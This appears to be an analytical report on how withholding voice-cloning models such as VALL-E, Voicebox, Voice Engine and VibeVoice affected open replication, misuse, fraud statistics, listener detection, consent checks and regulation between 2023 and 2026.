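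On a consumer graphics card, F5-TTS produced 10 seconds of speech in 3.1 seconds at its most accurate setting, or 1.5 seconds with half as many steps. Its ethics statement calls the work "purely a research project", the phrase Microsoft's team had used four months earlier about VALL-E 2. It also calls watermarks and a detector "imperative". But Chen, Niu and colleagues released their model's weights, which Microsoft's researchers had not done, so they cannot make people who run the model on their own computers use a watermark.

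### How long the delay lasted

The table measures time from each announcement. The last column shows when an open model reached roughly the error rate and similarity that the company had published.

| Withheld model | First outside implementation | First public weights of that type | First open model with similar scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E, January 2023 | 6 days | 7 months | 18 months (CosyVoice) |
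| Voicebox, June 2023 | 13 months | 16 months | 16 months (F5-TTS), for similarity only |
| VALL-E 2, June 2024 | – | – | 4 months (F5-TTS) |

These are upper limits, because someone probably wrote code for Voicebox well before the Emilia researchers rebuilt it, as enhuiz did for VALL-E. An open model that nobody ran on these tests could also have reached the scores sooner.

The evidence is clearest for VALL-E. Alibaba's open model CosyVoice, described in a July 2024 paper, had an error rate of 3.6% and a similarity of 0.66 when Chen, Niu and colleagues tested it, compared with 5.9% and 0.580 for VALL-E. The tests differ, but the gaps are wide enough that VALL-E would be unlikely to come out ahead if both models took the same test.

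The gap between F5-TTS and Voicebox is too small to be sure which is better. F5-TTS had a word error rate of 2.4% and a similarity score of 0.66, and Voicebox had 1.9% and 0.662. Both teams tested on LibriSpeech but used different clips. Earlier developers had not released their lists of reference samples, so Chen, Niu and colleagues made and published a new test of 1,127 clips. They also used Whisper as the speech recogniser, where Meta had used HuBERT. Real recordings score 0.754 for similarity in Meta's test and 0.69 in the newer one, so the choice of test matters. Compared with real speech in the same test, F5-TTS reached 96% of the similarity and Voicebox 88%. But Voicebox reached 94% on a third set of only 40 clips, so most of its apparent disadvantage may come from the clips.

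VALL-E 2 is also almost level with F5-TTS, with a word error rate of 2.4% and a speaker similarity of 0.643 in the results Chen, Niu and colleagues list. Microsoft's main results give VALL-E 2 an error rate of 1.5%, but they evidently used a different speech recogniser, because real speech scored 1.6% in those results and 2.2% in Chen and Niu's. Neither comparison covers listeners' ratings, on which Microsoft based its "human parity" claim.

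OpenAI published no comparable scores for Voice Engine. When it previewed the model in March 2024, Plachtaa's weights had been public for seven months and needed a shorter sample than Voice Engine did. The public could already clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, so OpenAI was withholding at most a better or easier way to do it.

For VALL-E, the delay that mattered most for misuse was probably the seven months before the public had usable weights. The software available after six days could not yet generate speech, and a fraudster does not need a model that matches Microsoft's scores. Microsoft could have eliminated this delay by releasing its own weights in January 2023, and it probably shortened the delay by publishing the method in such detail.

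### VibeVoice: released, then withdrawn

Fourteen months after saying it had no plans to open VALL-E 2 to the public, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a different model that could clone voices. The release is dated August 25, 2025 in the log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). The model generates up to 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers, and can take each voice from a recording. The *VibeVoice Technical Report* claims better results than other open and proprietary dialogue models.

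VibeVoice handles such long recordings by compressing speech far more than VALL-E does. VALL-E uses 600 codes for each second of speech, while VibeVoice uses 7.5 frames, each a single set of continuous numbers. This fits the VibeVoice report's claim of 80 times better compression. Ninety minutes of speech takes 40,500 frames, within the roughly 64,000 positions the smaller VibeVoice model can handle at once.

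*VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, by Bezzam, reproduces Microsoft's model card, which prohibits impersonating anyone without their explicit, recorded consent, as well as disinformation and live voice conversion on calls. The card also describes a spoken disclaimer in every file, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests to detect abuse. These safeguards suit a hosted service better than a downloadable model, because Microsoft cannot log what happens on someone else's computer and the MIT licence lets people modify the software.

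Microsoft took the repository down within ten days. vibevoice-community (2025), a group of outside developers, dates its backup to September 4 and says that Microsoft had removed both the repository and the models. On September 5 Microsoft restored the page without the code, explaining that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", but it did not say what they had done. In an earlier version of the notice, preserved in a December 2025 copy of the page, Microsoft said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could meet that condition, because other people already had the software. Microsoft has since dropped the condition from the notice and now says only that it removed the code.

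The model came in two sizes, named 1.5B and 7B after the approximate number of parameters in their language models. Microsoft still links to the 1.5B weights, and its Hugging Face page listed them with about 35,000 recent downloads in mid-2026. The community's account suggests they may have been offline for a time in September 2025, but Microsoft's notice mentions only the code. Microsoft doesn't list the 7B weights, but other people host them, including in the version Bezzam contributed, which works with a widely used software library.

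After Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice, a community group restored the code and added fine-tuning tools, which let users train the model further on a particular voice or a new language. The withdrawal ended whatever influence Microsoft had over the software's development but did little to hinder people who wanted to clone voices with it.

Microsoft limited the next version to a fixed set of voices. Released on December 3, 2025, this smaller real-time model starts speaking in about 300 milliseconds. Microsoft supplied each voice only in "embedded format", meaning the numbers that the network would otherwise compute from a recording, and gave reducing deepfake risk and speed as its reasons. Anyone who wanted a custom voice had to contact the company. The community developers report that Microsoft had removed the cloning capability from the model itself, so the restriction does not depend on users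 obeying a licence. A team might rebuild the missing part, but that takes far more work than copying a deleted repository.

Microsoft seems to have lost few users through this limited release. In mid-2026 the real-time model had about 649,000 recent downloads, 18 times as many as the 1.5B model. There was clearly plenty of demand for open speech models without cloning, though the figures do not show that people were indifferent to cloning, because the real-time model is also smaller and faster.

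Microsoft acted within days and still could not recall VibeVoice, which is good evidence for deciding about cloning before release. It is weaker evidence that withholding the model would have prevented much misuse. By VibeVoice's release in August 2025, F5-TTS had been public for ten months and CosyVoice for about a year, so someone who only wanted to fake a short message had other tools. VibeVoice mainly added long conversations between several cloned speakers, and that is the capability Microsoft could have withheld.

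## 2023 to 2026: misuse, detection and public policy while the models were withheld

Start-ups were selling voice cloning through ordinary websites, so people who wanted to misuse a cloned voice did not have to install open weights. The best known of these start-ups is ElevenLabs, founded by former employees of Google and Palantir. According to Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events*, it announced a $2 million funding round and a beta version of its speech generator on January 23, 2023, 18 days after the VALL-E paper.

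Misuse followed within a week. Vice found that 4chan users appeared to have used ElevenLabs' product to imitate the voices of Emma Watson, Joe Rogan and others reciting racist material. ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reported that some posters claimed the company had banned them, while others shared links to the demo. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reported that by February 1 ElevenLabs had promised to stop free users from creating custom voices, launch a detector for AI-generated audio and ban accounts reported for harmful content.

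That week is the closest thing to a test of Microsoft giving the public free access to VALL-E, and it suggests that casual abuse would have begun almost at once. ElevenLabs could tighten its rules within days because it ran its model on its own servers, but anyone willing to pay about $5 a month could still clone voices.

### What the services checked

Two years later, many of the safeguards were still weak. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes how the non-profit Consumer Reports tested six free or cheap cloning services. Its researchers tried to copy a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let them do so after they ticked a box or made a similar declaration saying they had the right to use the voice.

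Descript and Resemble AI had stricter checks. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, and Resemble AI required live audio rather than an uploaded file. NBC Miami reported that the testers defeated Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer. As a result, some news reports counted five services with weak safeguards, while Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* criticised four. Descript had the best consent check but, like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, asked new customers only for a name, an email address or both, which would make it hard to trace a fraudulent clip to a person.

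Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs, in its reply to Consumer Reports, said it screens customers, gives users a voice-based test and blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. The researchers were still able to clone their colleague's voice.

### The Biden robocall and other fakes

Robocalls imitating President Joe Biden went out two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of January 23, 2024. They used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and discouraged people from voting (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Steven Kramer, a political consultant, organised the calls. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that Kramer's associate Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, made the recording with ElevenLabs and was paid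 $150.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, fined Kramer $6 million and the company that transmitted the calls $1 million. Kramer admitted creating the calls, but a jury acquitted him of every state charge in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The case shows that the withheld models would have added little to this kind of misuse, since a magician with a cheap subscription had already produced a clone good enough to send to thousands of voters.

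Brookman lists other fakes, including a recording in which a leading Slovak candidate seemed to boast of rigging an election. In another fake, from August 2024, former president Barack Obama seemed to regret that an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump had failed. In Maryland, a school athletic director reportedly cloned the principal's voice to make racist and antisemitic remarks after the two discussed the director's poor performance. Brookman writes that in the vast majority of the cases he describes, the perpetrators used commercial tools rather than building their own.

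Voice fraud is also older than any of the withheld models. In a case reported in 2019, the managing director of a British energy company wired $240,000 to Hungary after a call that seemed to come from his boss. Better models later made such fraud cheaper and more convincing.

### What the fraud figures count

The FBI first reported AI-related fraud separately in its figures for 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, publishes a much larger total for impersonation scams, but most of these scams don't need a cloned voice.

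| US figure for 2025 | Reported losses | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, all internet crime complaints | $20.9 billion | Every type of complaint, with or without AI |
| FBI, complaints that mention AI | $893 million | Text, images, video and audio |
| FBI, distress scams using AI | Just over $5 million | Imitations of a relative in an emergency |
| FTC, impostor scams | $3.5 billion | Impersonation by text, phone, email and other means |

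The $5 million figure is the closest to a measure of losses from voice cloning alone. According to PPC Land's account of the FBI report, it covers scams in which a cloned voice imitates a family member. It is about 0.6% of the losses in complaints mentioning AI. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of those losses. Some of that fraud used fake voices of celebrities and executives, and criminals also use cloned voices to support fraudulent emails to companies, but the FBI's categories do not separate these cases from other uses of AI.

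Actual losses to voice-cloning scams could be well above $5 million. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI, and many victims never learn how the criminals deceived them. But some victims may blame AI for a call made by a human impersonator, since families were losing money to callers posing as grandchildren long before anyone could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech.

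The FTC's total is even weaker evidence about cloning. The FTC (2026) reports that losses to impostor scams nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, a period that includes the spread of cloning services. But in a consumer alert, the FTC (2026) attributes part of a 40% rise in reports of government impostors to messages about unpaid road tolls, most of them texts. Neither agency's figures are broken down by the model used to fake a voice. The FBI also has no AI total from before 2025 for comparison, so these statistics cannot show whether withholding VALL-E, Voicebox or Voice Engine reduced fraud.

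In February 2024 Consumer Reports asked people across the United States about their experiences with scam calls that may have used cloned voices. One respondent, who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence, was fooled by a caller who sounded like a nephew and knew family details. Another heard a convincing imitation of her grandson but was not fooled, because the caller used the wrong name for her. Neither account proves that the voice was cloned, but both suggest that what a caller knows about the family can matter as much as how the caller sounds.

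### Telling a clone from a real voice

Barrington and colleagues tested voice clones of 220 people, made with ElevenLabs, the service used for the Biden robocall. In one experiment, 300 listeners heard clips one at a time and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real recordings. Longer clips made the task somewhat easier, but the average clip lasted only about five seconds.

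Another 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be AI-generated. The median listener answered "same person" for 83% of pairs that matched a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% of pairs from one real speaker and 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices. This test is closer to a fraudulent call, since the victim is usually trying to identify the caller rather than detect a synthetic voice.

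Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, got an even weaker result from listeners. They made 40 clones with ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of speech from each person, and asked 50 people in Britain to label them and 40 real voices. Listeners called 58% of the clones human, compared with 62% of the real voices. To separate the ability to tell the two apart from a general tendency to answer "human", the researchers used a standard measure of sensitivity:

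d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real voices called human, F is the share of clones called human, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A listener who cannot tell real voices from clones scores zero. The average listener scored 0.10, which was not statistically different from zero. When the team mixed in AI voices that did not copy anyone, a new group of 50 listeners called 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human, and the score was still only 0.13.

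Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, background noise and other small sounds from all the clips, which may have taken away useful clues. But a criminal can also clean up a recording and discard poor attempts before making a call.

A newer study, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), found that clones still lose some of the speaker's identity. Its 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures, including clones made with Cartesia's commercial model Sonic 3. They heard a clone and a real recording as the same person in 59% of responses, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one person made on different occasions and 26% for recordings of two different people. The gap between clones and real speech was only ten points because people often fail to recognise an unfamiliar speaker from one recording to the next.

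Tests with unfamiliar voices are a poor model for a scam involving a grandchild, whose voice the victim knows. In 78% of all trials by Tang and Groh, the listener did not correctly name the person in the reference recording. Familiarity helps people hear different recordings as the same speaker, but it might also help them notice a flaw in a clone. Fear and a poor phone line could help the criminal, but none of these experiments tested their effects.

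A short lesson does not seem to be enough to make people reliable at spotting AI voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners caught about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices. Software can do better in some conditions, but Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection tools analyse a recording afterwards and cannot warn someone during a call.

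The studies tested commercial products, not the withheld models. Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024, so by then customers could buy voice clones that unaided listeners struggled to tell from real speech. Releasing a model as good as VALL-E 2 after that would have added little to a criminal's chance of sounding human, though it might still have made cloning cheaper or easier. The gap between the withheld models and commercial products could have been larger in early 2023, but these experiments did not cover that period.

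### Would wider access have caused more harm?

Withholding the models probably prevented some casual abuse. A free cloning feature in a popular product would have reached many people who would never search for a specialist service, and the 4chan episode shows how quickly some of them would have misused it. This argument is strongest for OpenAI, which already ran its voice model inside ChatGPT. Downloadable VALL-E weights would have attracted fewer casual users, though other people could have built a simple website around them.

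Withholding the models did much less to prevent organised fraud, because criminals could pay ElevenLabs or one of its competitors, or run one of the open copies that outsiders had built from the published methods. Defenders of restraint can fairly argue that each extra provider gives a banned customer another place to go, and that every company should add safeguards rather than the most careful one dropping its own. Even so, the effect of one company's decision depends heavily on what its competitors do.

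*AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (Wright, 2024) quotes Andrew Grotto, a Stanford security fellow and former White House cybersecurity official, who supported withholding the model until OpenAI had more protections against abuse. ElevenLabs and Speechify could both copy a real person's voice at the time, although the article states that they could not. A clone made with ElevenLabs had reached New Hampshire voters two months earlier. OpenAI's announcement drew attention to the danger, but at least some of its audience came away thinking it was still in the future.

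The limited trial could have helped OpenAI learn which safeguards worked, for example whether partners obtained real consent and whether a watermark survived editing, even if the robocall had already shown that cloning was risky. Other companies and regulators benefit from those findings only if OpenAI publishes them.

### Regulators, banks and the consent check

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on November 15, 2023, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On February 8, 2024, seven weeks before OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, the FCC (2024) announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) attributes this decision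 to the New Hampshire calls and to comments from 26 state attorneys general.

Under the FCC's ruling, robocalls with AI voices remain legal but must follow the existing restrictions on artificial and recorded voices, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The FCC's announcement overstated the ruling by calling AI voices in robocalls illegal. The ruling gave state attorneys general another way to pursue callers, but it did not require companies selling cloning tools to check consent.

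OpenAI's private briefings for officials may also have influenced policy, but the known sequence of events suggests that the robocall was the immediate cause of the FCC's decision. Courts have also begun to protect voices directly. PPC Land mentions an August 2025 ruling in Berlin that unauthorised AI copying of a voice violates personality rights. The court was responding to actual copying rather than to a withheld model.

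OpenAI's advice to banks seems to have had limited effect. Banks already had reason to act before OpenAI gave it, because in early 2023 a reporter used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice to get into his bank account. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future also warned that cloned voices could defeat voice-based authentication. Yet in November 2026 Tang and Groh still describe voice authentication as widely used to secure financial accounts. Their remark suggests that the industry as a whole has not abandoned the method, but it comes from an introduction, not a survey of banks, and some banks may have dropped voice authentication or added a second check.

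The evidence is mixed on whether withholding the models made consent checks standard. Microsoft and, later, OpenAI required them for their cloning services, but a year after OpenAI's appeal, four of the six services that Consumer Reports tested still only asked customers to say they had consent. Consumer Reports recommended much the same protections as OpenAI had, and added that companies should collect credit card details and refuse text containing phrases common in scams. Large developers may have helped define a responsible service, but competition did not force other companies to adopt the same protections.

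### The costs of waiting

Restricted access disadvantaged people with good reasons to clone a voice. Someone about to have throat or tongue surgery may have only a short time to record their natural speech. *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, a 2026 feasibility study, tested voice cloning before major tongue surgery in patients speaking four languages. Some of OpenAI's partners served patients, but other patients had no way to apply for access.

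The substitutes that limited the benefit of withholding the models also limited the harm to people who could have used them. A patient could buy a voice clone from a commercial service, and an engineer could use a model with open weights. Withholding probably most hurt people who needed a feature the alternatives lacked, such as good results from a very short old recording or in a poorly supported language. There is no count of how many people went without a voice as a result.

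Withholding the models created a problem for detection researchers, because a detector trained on one system's speech can miss speech from another. ElevenLabs gave the detection company Reality Defender more than 295 hours of synthetic audio, about a fifth of Reality Defender's training data, according to Biometric Update. Researchers outside Microsoft and Meta could not generate comparable collections from VALL-E or Voicebox when those models appeared. They had demonstration clips and, later, open copies of the models, whose output might carry different traces. OpenAI's API customers could generate as much Voice Engine speech as they could pay for, but only in preset voices, so they could not test how well a detector caught a clone of a person they chose.
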